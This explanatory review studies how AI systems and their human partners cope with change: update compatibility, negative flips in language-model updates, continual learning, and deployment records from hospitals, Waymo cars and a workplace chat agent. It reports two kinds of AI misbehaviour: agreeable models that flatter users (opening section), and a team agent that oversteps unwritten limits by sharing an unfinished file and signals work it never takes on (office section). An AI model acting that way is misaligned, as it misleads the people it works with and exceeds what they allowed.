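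Because of this preference, user satisfaction is an unreliable measure of adaptation. An agreeable model will get high ratings whether or not it understands what the person needs, and training on those ratings will make it even more agreeable. CollabLLM's gain in satisfaction is more convincing evidence of adaptation because people also finished sooner and its training rewarded the quality of the finished work.

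A model can also fail to adapt to a partner it understands, as the negotiations with a pushy teammate showed. Wu and colleagues report that many failures on their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark came after the model had identified the problem. An experimenter could distinguish adaptation from agreement by giving the model two users with the same needs but opposite opinions. The model should help both in the same way if it is adapting to their needs, but will give each the answer they already favored if it is merely agreeing.

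## Experiments on changed data and updated models

Many AI systems only give advice. A model predicts, for example, whether a defendant will miss a court date, and a person decides what to do. The person has to judge when to follow the model. If they follow it on a share s of the cases and work out the rest alone, the pair's accuracy is

s × (model's accuracy on the cases where they follow it) + (1 − s) × (person's accuracy on the rest).

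A person and a model together can do better than either alone if the person relies on the model only where it is stronger. People learn where that is from experience, but their knowledge can go out of date when new kinds of cases arrive or an update changes the model.

### Advice on unfamiliar cases

Researchers who study AI advice have usually split a data set at random, trained a model on one part and tested people on the other. The model then advises only on cases like those it was trained on. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argued that this makes the model look better than it is, and included cases unlike the training data in three large experiments. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) also examines people's reliance on models under covariate shift.

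Two of Liu's tasks used records of real defendants. In one, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in the other, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, people read a short online biography and picked the person's profession from a list of five. The researchers trained simple linear models on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies served as the unfamiliar cases.

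Each task had 1,296 participants from Mechanical Turk, divided equally among six conditions with different kinds of help. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when people and models worked separately.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
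| Release before trial | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

People with AI help did significantly worse than the model alone on familiar cases in every task. They did about as well as the model on unfamiliar defendants, but still did significantly worse on unfamiliar short biographies.

Liu and colleagues had hoped that people would compensate for the model's weaknesses on unfamiliar cases. The gap narrowed, but mainly because the model got worse. In the pre-trial task, accuracy on young defendants fell by 5 points for people working alone and by 13.4 points for the model. People could contribute little because they also found these cases harder.

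The experiments don't show how often shifts this large occur. The researchers chose the cut-offs for age and length to make the model's accuracy drop as much as possible, and then picked the most extreme of five random samples of test cases. The participants were also not judges, who might know more about young defendants.

### Do people notice the change?

In both defendant tasks, people agreed with the model less often on unfamiliar cases. This could mean that they had become suspicious, but agreement would have fallen somewhat even if they had ignored the model completely. If a person is right with probability h, a model is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, then on a yes-or-no question they agree with probability

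ha + (1 − h)(1 − a).

Combined with the pre-trial figures, this gives 54% on familiar cases and 51% on unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues' measure of agreement also includes people who never saw the model's predictions, so it partly reflects how similar people's own judgments are to models' predictions.

People's agreement with the model's wrong predictions is more informative. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who agrees with a wrong prediction is wrong too. If people's errors were unrelated to the model's, they would agree with its wrong predictions more often on unfamiliar cases in the pre-trial task (44% compared with 39%), because they are less accurate there. But they agreed less often on unfamiliar cases in both defendant tasks. People therefore avoided some of the model's new mistakes, though perhaps without noticing anything unusual about the defendants. The model's mistakes on young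 defendants may have been less like the ones people make. With biographies, however, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions more often on unfamiliar cases.

*Warnings and Endorsements* tests numerical predictions, which a person can correct by a large or small amount. Suppose a model's forecasts are 2 units too low on familiar cases and 10 units too low on unusual ones. Someone who adds 6 every time will be wrong by 4 units on both. People made this kind of mistake in the paper's first experiment. When they saw a mixture of familiar and unusual cases, their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind, who could learn a single correction without having to recognise which kind each case was.

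Trained professionals can fail to recognise bad advice from AI. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that nurses tested with AI predictions did not reliably recognise when the predictions were right or wrong. On certain tasks, poor predictions cancelled out the nurses' own strengths. The advice seemed to change how the nurses assessed the patient, so the researchers don't think they were lazy or had handed the decision over to the machine.

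### Warnings and explanations

Software can sometimes help people who can't tell which cases are unusual by flagging those cases. In a second experiment, *Warnings and Endorsements* showed people a warning when a case had values unlike those in the training data. The warning brought their answers an average of 35% closer to the best possible prediction. A message confirming that a case was familiar brought them 28% closer, and both messages together brought them 49% closer. In a third experiment, the messages also worked when some cases were only slightly outside the training range.

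Such a warning would miss concept shift, because the inputs look the same as before. To act on a warning, the person also needs an idea of how to correct the model or a better way to decide.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park et al., 2021) turned a measure of how unusual an input was into a confidence score for users of health software. Participants trusted results with a high score and disregarded those with a low one. But *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that people followed wrong recommendations even when told the system was not confident. Its participants compared the sizes of large crowds and identified similar-looking animals, and they accepted wrong advice even on tasks they usually got right. All four kinds of information the researchers gave people about the system increased their trust in it.

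The two studies used different tasks and messages, so they don't show why one kind of score worked and the other didn't. The wording of a score may matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave people an AI's error rate in a medical setting, expressed either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk protected people better from the AI's mistakes, even though "90% accurate" and "wrong 10% of the time" mean the same thing.

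Explanations seem to help less than warnings. Some of Liu and colleagues' participants could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed, or delete words from a biography. In the defendant tasks, people found these interactive explanations more useful than fixed highlights, but they did not make better decisions. They were more likely to name age and race as important, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. The interactive versions also took about 12 minutes instead of 7. An explanation shows how the model reached its answer, but a person may still be unable to tell that the same reasoning is unsound for a 19-year-old.

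Designers could leave the weighing of the two judgements to a formula instead. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tests one of the form

estimate = β₀ + β₁ × (human judgement) + β₂ × (AI judgement).

The researchers fitted the three weights β₀, β₁ and β₂ on some topics and tested the formula on a topic they had left out. For some topics, accuracy fell little or not at all. On forecasting questions about prices, the formula did better than one fitted to price questions, perhaps because it was fitted to more data. But the relation between human and AI judgements varied among topics in ways the researchers describe as difficult to anticipate, so a formula fitted to past cases can go out of date, just as a person's habits can.

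### When an update changes the model

Suppose an update replaces a model that is right on 80 of 100 cases. Before the update, the user knows which 80 those are, accepts the model's advice on them and solves 15 of the other 20 alone, so the pair gets 95 cases right.

The new model is right on 90 cases, including all 20 that the old one got wrong, but it is wrong on 10 of the 80 that the old one got right. A user who keeps the same habits still accepts the model's advice on those 80 cases, and it is now right on only 70 of them. The user also still solves 15 of the other 20 alone, although the new model would get all 20 right. Together, the user and the model get 85 cases right, 10 fewer than before the update and 5 fewer than the new model alone.

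Bansal and colleagues introduced update compatibility in 2019 to measure this problem. As a formula, it is

C = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model gets right).

Here C is 70/80, or 87.5%. If the user keeps the same habits, the pair gets 80C + 15 cases right, so the new model's overall accuracy doesn't affect the result. Once the user learns which cases the new model gets wrong, the pair can do better than before. The table assumes that the user can still solve three-quarters of those cases.

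| Model | Right when working alone | Pair with old habits | Pair after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| New, C = 87.5% | 90 | 85 | 97.5 |
| New, C = 100% | 90 | 95 | 97.5 |

With the less compatible update, the pair gets 10 fewer answers right per 100 cases than with the old model while the user keeps old habits, and 2.5 more per 100 after the user relearns. If the user takes 100 cases to notice the change, the pair needs another 400 to make up the loss. If another update causes the same trouble before then, the pair would have done better to keep the old model.

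*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) also reports a test of this with people playing a game. In each of 150 rounds, a person received advice from a model and could accept it or work out the answer alone. At round 75, the researchers replaced the model, which was right 80% of the time, with one that was right 85% of the time. Some people got a new model whose errors were compatible with what they had learned, while others got one that made errors where the old model had been reliable.

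Compatible updates improved the team's performance, while incompatible ones made it worse even though the model had improved. Over the course of the game, people learned where the first model went wrong and performance settled. The update then disrupted performance before it settled again. As the table shows, the compatible update can't have helped people who kept exactly the same habits, so some people must have learned to accept advice they used to reject.

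The game gave people a good chance to learn because they made many similar decisions in a row. Someone who sees a few varied cases a week might take months to discover that an update introduced a new kind of error. This is an example of the problem described earlier, in which a partner changes faster than a person can follow.

### Training a model to keep its old successes

When Bansal and colleagues trained models on more data in three high-stakes areas, the models became more accurate, but compatibility could be surprisingly low. Ordinary training minimises total error, so it gives a new mistake the same weight as any other, even in cases where users relied on the model.

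Their solution adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

total loss = Σ loss(all cases) + λ × Σ loss(cases the old model got right).

When λ is 0, this is ordinary training, and when λ is 1, the cases the old model got right count double. Raising λ makes the new model more compatible but usually somewhat less accurate.

Suppose engineers must choose between two updates to the 80% model. Update A is the one in the worked example, with 10 errors, all on cases the old model got right. Update B has 13 errors, but only 2 are on cases the old model got right. If each error counts as a loss of 1, A's total is 10 + 10λ and B's is 13 + 2λ, so training favors B when λ is above 3/8. If the person's habits don't change, a pair with A gets 85 cases right and a pair with B gets 93, even though B is the less accurate model.

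The penalty protects every case the old model got right, whether or not anyone relied on it. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user instead. In one test, choosing a version of the method for each user improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by an average of 12.7%, with gains of 60.5% for one user and 3.9% for another. Several versions made the average worse. The "users" were groups in a data set, with labels such as "husband" and "own-child", so the result doesn't show what real people would have noticed.

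### Answers lost in language-model updates

When something that used to work stops working, software engineers call it a regression. Researchers also use the term negative flip for a single case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong, so it equals 1 − C.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for negative flips in six updates of open language models. Five were updates between models of similar ability within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in all five, but each new model also got some questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly. For example, one programming problem was to find the number of collisions when n cars drive towards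 n others. Qwen2.5 correctly returned n × n, while Qwen3 returned n(n − 1)/2.

On one set of programming problems, the old models had between 43 and 125 right answers that counted for the comparison, and 10 to 17 of them became wrong after each update. The flip rate was therefore between 8% (10 of 125) and 40% (17 of 43). On another set, the old models had between 121 and 296 right answers, and 17 to 40 of them became wrong after the updates. Even the lowest rates possible given these numbers would matter to a user who had stopped checking the model's answers to such problems.

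These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights) and came out between 2023 and 2025, and Sheng and Lu switched off the only reasoning mode available. Leading models in 2026 could have quite different flip rates. Comparing one answer from each model can also exaggerate lasting losses. If two models each solve a problem on 70% of attempts, the second will fail 30% of the time after the first has succeeded, even though it is no worse than the first. Sheng and Lu removed this randomness by always choosing the most probable token, but a small change in wording could still reverse a borderline answer. They cite a proposal by Cacioli (2026) to measure change by sampling each model repeatedly.

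An update to a programming assistant can lose answers that had seemed secure, not just those the old model barely got right. Sheng and Lu tested how well the old model's low confidence predicted which of its correct answers would become wrong after an update. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lost answer ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the five updates, it was 0.74 to 0.84 on a large multiple-choice test but only 0.44 to 0.64 on the first programming set.

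The new model's confidence predicted flips well on the multiple-choice test, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions that the old model had answered correctly. In practice, nobody knows in advance which questions those are, and on the full set the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Comparing the two models' probabilities for the same text often helped with programming and harder mathematics, but no single signal worked best for every task and update.

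Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This recovers some lost answers but gives up some of the new model's improvements. In one mathematics test, this method caught 40% of the flips. Only one of the examples they discuss had a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points, and they had chosen the signal after seeing the results. Keeping the old model running would be hard to justify on that evidence.

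Engineers can also try to prevent flips when they train a model. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that learn to recognise new classes. A classifier's margin is roughly how far its score for the right class exceeds the next highest. When the margin shrinks, a slight change in the model can make it wrong where it used to be confidently right. According to the paper, protecting the margins of old classes can make the model worse at learning new ones. This is much the same trade-off as in Bansal's penalty.

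Counting flips is much easier than predicting them. An organisation can save its test questions and the old model's answers, run the new model on the same questions and read the answers that got worse. This comparison requires no access to the model's weights, and it produces a list of new errors to show users, who could then change their habits without discovering each error themselves.

### Why systems seldom keep learning in use

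A system that learned from every case could in principle adapt to changes in its surroundings without waiting for an update. One reason developers rarely allow this is forgetting, in which training on new material damages earlier skills. Suppose a model has a single weight, and it does the old task best when that weight is 2 and the new task best when it is 5. Training on the new task alone moves the weight to 5, because that training doesn't measure performance on the old task. A large network has many more weights, so some setting of them may suit both tasks, but training only on new data doesn't favor that setting over ones that suit only the new task.

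The standard remedies give training a reason to preserve old skills. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)².

Here wᵢ is a weight, wᵢ,old is its value before the new training, and Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance to earlier tasks. The penalty slows forgetting by making important weights harder to change, which can also make new tasks harder to learn. Bansal's penalty acts on the model's answers instead, so the weights can change freely as long as the old answers stay right.

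A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Although the later tasks were no harder, accuracy on each new task fell from about 89% early in the series to about 77% by the 2,000th task, roughly what a simple linear model achieves.

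Part of the cause was that many units in the network had stopped responding to any input. Training adjusts a unit according to how its output affects the error, so a unit whose output is always zero receives no adjustment and stays inactive. Continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random starting values kept the networks able to learn. The experiments used much smaller networks than current language models, so they do not show how quickly a language model would lose plasticity.

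Even a system that learned without either problem would need retesting, because each change produces an untested model. Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that an update has made the model wrong on less than 1% of the cases it used to get right. It would need to test about 300 randomly chosen cases from that group and find no errors, because if the true loss were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital could manage this for two updates a year, but a system that learned every night would need the same test every morning, and its users would have to keep learning where it goes wrong.

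Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning new things without losing old ones, is still an active research problem for language models in 2026. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) aims to diagnose how well models keep old skills and acquire new ones. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) seeks a shared explanation for forgetting and plasticity loss, the declining ability to learn new things. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) examines self-generated replay, in which a model writes its own practice examples of what it learned earlier. This could help when the original training data is no longer available, though the model can only rehearse what it still remembers.

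Researchers also disagree about how to predict forgetting. One candidate is the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved a model's output probabilities. Sheng and Lu cite two 2025 studies, one that found it a strong and consistent predictor and one that found its value limited and inconsistent. Without a reliable predictor, developers have to test for forgetting after each round of training.

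For now, developers usually keep a language model's weights fixed between releases and adapt it through the text it receives, including saved notes. This avoids the forgetting that further training can cause, and deleting a bad note is easier than undoing training. But Sheng and Lu point out that even with fixed weights, new standing instructions or changes to the software that runs an agent can cause regressions, so these changes also need testing on tasks the agent already handled well.

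## Records of deployed systems in hospitals, on roads and in offices

Changes in hospitals and on public roads come without warning and several at a time, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides when to change the task or replace a partner. A system that handles these real changes badly can hurt people. Records of real use also cover events that no researcher could stage, such as a new disease reaching 24 hospitals or a power cut across nearly a third of a city.

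Records of deployed systems usually have no comparison group. When a hospital's alerts rise during a pandemic, there is no identical hospital without a pandemic to compare it with. Reporting is also selective. For example, a school bus camera records the self-driving cars that pass illegally, but nobody counts the ones that wait. Several things often change at once, so the cause of a failure can be unclear even when its timing is known to the minute. Many accounts also come from interested parties, such as the company that runs the cars or the school district that wants them to stay away during school runs.

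### A sepsis alert before and during the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns staff before a patient becomes seriously ill. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model for this purpose, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

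The first version was a form of logistic regression, which estimates risk as

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)).

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as a test result, and each b is a weight. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the weights as static. The model therefore couldn't adjust when a hospital began to receive a different kind of patient.

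Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested this version of the Epic Sepsis Model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, meaning it scored a random stay with sepsis higher than a random stay without it only 63% of the time. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms.

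Epic disputed the study. A co-author of the study, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The first version of Epic's tool also used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Such a score can look accurate once the patient's stay is over, even though the alert gave the doctor no new information.

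These hospital stays date from December 2018 to October 2019, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports, so the pandemic can't explain the poor result. Both the move from Epic's test data to another hospital and the change of definition may have contributed. In other external tests, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

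In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, a period in which the arrival of COVID-19 changed the patient population. They aligned the hospitals by the week of each one's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
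|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there, which alone would raise the share of patients with alerts. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of only 14%. The rest of the rise, and the extra 410 alerts a day, must have come from patients who were sicker or ill in a different way.

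The number of alerts per patient more than doubled, so a nurse with as many patients as before had more than twice as many alerts to answer. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that there were too many, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. The counts support the nurses' complaint, because the pause coincided with the rise. The counts don't show how many alerts staff ignored, or whether the extra alerts or the pause harmed anyone.

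They also don't show that the model had become less accurate, because Wong and colleagues didn't test its accuracy. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have been for patients in real danger. Even then, an alert could prompt the wrong response, because many hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infections. The right response to a high score may therefore have changed along with the model's inputs.

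Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. It outperformed the first version at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. These results were broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

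| Health system | AUROC of version 2 | Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A threshold chosen at one hospital can transfer poorly to another, even when each has trained the model on its own data. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37.

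An AUROC calculated per stay also doesn't reflect how staff experience the model, because they have to respond to each alert when it arrives, without knowing how the stay will end. A hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the total but wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

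The second version's results come from the period just after each site had trained and installed it, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform after another sudden change in patients. They may also slightly overstate its performance, because the study counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after installation, which suggests this effect was small. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

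### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) says that the lack of traffic lights during a power cut confused Waymo's fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) instead attributes the cars' delays to requests for confirmation. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns, and the company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asks for confirmation before it goes. With so many signals dark at once,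 these requests spiked and formed a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

If this account is right, the cars recognised the unusual input and had a suitable behaviour for it. The weak point was the remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers a car's question. Suppose ten people each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At five requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute, and after half an hour 150 requests are waiting. A new one then takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. (The numbers are invented, because Waymo's account doesn't say how many requests or helpers there were.)

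Each car followed the same rule during the power cut as on a normal day. Repeated tests of one car at one dark signal would therefore find nothing wrong. Waymo says the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The rule relied on cars rarely needing help at the same time, but many needed it at once during the city-wide power cut.

Some waiting robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote helpers treat each car as a separate case. Lee and colleagues excluded autonomous driving from their argument for a central coordinator because each vehicle plans for itself. But a company whose cars block each other could use such a coordinator.

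During the outage, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then announced a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Smart Cities Dive reported on 5 January 2026 that the company was rolling out the update across its fleet. Fewer requests for confirmation would shorten the queue, but fewer of the cars' decisions would be checked. The announcement includes no test results, so the public evidence doesn't show whether the change would prevent another jam.

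Waymo's account is detailed and useful, but it is the company's own description of its failure. Logs of when each car requested help and when it received an answer would show how much of the delay came from slow answers and how much from traffic that would have blocked the cars anyway.

### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, cameras on Austin's school buses repeatedly recorded Waymo cars driving past. The road-safety regulator NHTSA had already opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports of a similar event.

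| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo assures the Austin school district that software updates are in place |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes updating all affected cars, by its own account |
| 20 November 2025 | The district counts 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall for the software of 3,067 vehicles |
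| Mid-January 2026 | The district's count reaches 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the recall worked |

According to the recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus would in some circumstances set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Austin ISD told Waymo in its letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of the 19 violations came after the company's assurance of 5 November. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets during morning and afternoon school runs, and according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo refused.

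Waymo said that the update had brought a "material improvement". The Austin counts are compatible with this but don't prove it. The letter gives an average of 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January, so there were five more in the roughly eight weeks after 20 November. If two of those weeks were holidays, the old rate would have produced about nine. But even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be five or fewer by chance about 12% of the time. The number of cars on the road and of buses they met may also have changed.

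The company also says that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do, and that human drivers committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. But human drivers make far more trips, so a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group met, which the published counts don't include.

In one case, the driving software was only part of the problem. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, reports that the car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A helper in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers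 also passed the bus.

The helper's answer here was wrong, whereas the answers in San Francisco came too slowly. The car had stopped and sent the right question, so updating how it detects buses wouldn't necessarily have prevented the violation. The NTSB doesn't say why the helper made the mistake. A designer could have the car stay stopped when it detects flashing lights that contradict the answer, but the car would then need another way to resolve the disagreement.

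People around the cars also adapted. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and a spokesperson says in Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, that the district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop. This may protect children, but it also means that dangerous incidents could fall without any improvement in the software.

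The matter was still open in November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026) states that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix on 17 November 2025. The agency had nearly a year after that date to collect reports and only a few months before it, so this doesn't mean that the fix made things worse. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog report, notes that the total is hidden, so the rates before and after the fix can't be compared. It also reports Waymo's statement that the company has had no citations since March.

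NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. Waymo met the Austin district in December 2025 to collect data on different light patterns, so the company may have suspected that some buses looked unlike those in its training data, which would be an environment shift. But the cause could equally be a badly chosen rule about when to start moving, mistakes by remote helpers, or a mix that varies by incident.

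### An agent in the team chat

Offices have fewer written rules than roads, and colleagues learn most of what they need to know by working together. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when a large technology company added a language-model agent to more than 20 existing teams. The agent, called Team Agent, had its own account and could work in chats, documents, code and bug lists. It answered when someone tagged it but also acted unprompted, for example by filing a bug or scheduling a meeting. Each team's copy had its own memory.

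The agent sent more than 11,000 responses over five months. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the interviewees were software engineers, and the others were researchers and managers. Some had used the agent for five months and some for only a week. The researchers deliberately included some people with good opinions of it and some with bad opinions.

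Some of the agent's successes depended on it acting uninvited. It found a software fault in a way that one user thought no person would have tried. It also persuaded two people who were dominating a channel of 1,500 members to continue in a side thread. When a manager asked about design documents, the agent found one that had been posted a month earlier and that everyone had overlooked. The manager then approved the document.

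But it often broke rules that nobody had written down:

- Teams know which documents are old or only speculative. The agent treated them all as current and covered some with comments about contradictions that were just differences between versions. One morning, developers stopped their own work to deal with these comments.
- A senior executive may belong to a team's workspace without handling its daily problems. The agent tagged a vice-president in 16 separate bugs.
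- People can have access to a file without being free to pass it on. When someone told colleagues that their poster was going well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished version.
- A lively argument isn't always a conflict. The agent interrupted debates to suggest a meeting, which people then had to decline.

The agent's emoji reactions caused a less obvious problem. In these chats, a reaction can mean that someone has seen a request and is dealing with it, a convention like the hint codes in Hanabi. The agent added reactions without taking on the work. One person who had asked for help found that colleagues stayed silent because they assumed somebody was handling it.

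A fixed rule could prevent some of these mistakes, but it could also make the agent less useful. To protect privacy, the developers kept one-to-one conversations with the agent out of its group discussions. Some users then found it less helpful than a human project manager, who can use what they have heard in private without repeating it. Several people said that even their human colleagues struggle to judge what they may share, so a few lines of instructions wouldn't solve the problem.

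People adjusted to the agent in different ways. One team treated it like a new employee and gave it low-risk tasks in the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Another used it only in closed-off situations where little could go wrong. Some people watched everything it did, and others ignored it. Several changed how they dealt with each other, moving discussions about hiring to channels the agent couldn't see or setting up private chats without it. The agent also sent people private messages about their tone, and one person said this made them feel they had to sound positive all the time.

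People found it harder to tell whether the agent was adjusting to them. One user asked it to respond less often and it agreed, but the user couldn't see what had changed in its memory. An agent that adapts through saved text can show people that text so they can check whether it has understood a correction. Qadri and colleagues recommend giving an agent little freedom to act on its own at first, and more as it proves reliable. Some teams had already improvised a version of this, but the study didn't compare it with giving the agent full freedom from the start.

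The interviews are good evidence that these breakdowns happen and of how they feel to the people involved. They can't show how common the breakdowns are, because the researchers picked participants for their contrasting views. One participant suspected that their team was using its chat less, but the study relied on what people said and didn't measure chat use. All the participants worked for one company whose staff are unusually willing to try new AI systems. Google employees, including the agent's developers, wrote the paper, but a separate group of researchers ran the interviews and didn't share the raw data with the developers.

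### A field experiment on AI and teamwork

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), by Karim Lakhani and colleagues, is a field experiment on how generative AI affects the way teams perform, combine expertise and engage socially. It was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before they saw the results. This makes it harder to report only favorable results, a weakness of many records of deployed systems.

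A field experiment also compares people working under different conditions, so a gain measured in one is better evidence of AI's effect than a gain in a before-and-after record. Such a gain would be compatible with the complaints about Team Agent, because an AI can help people with a task even if it can't determine when to speak in an established team or which draft a colleague isn't ready to share.

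But none of the three outcomes measures adaptability. People may perform better with an AI because they adjust their questions until they get something useful, even if the AI adapts to them only by answering what they type. To test adaptation, researchers would have to change the model, the partner or the kind of task partway through and measure how much of the benefit remained.
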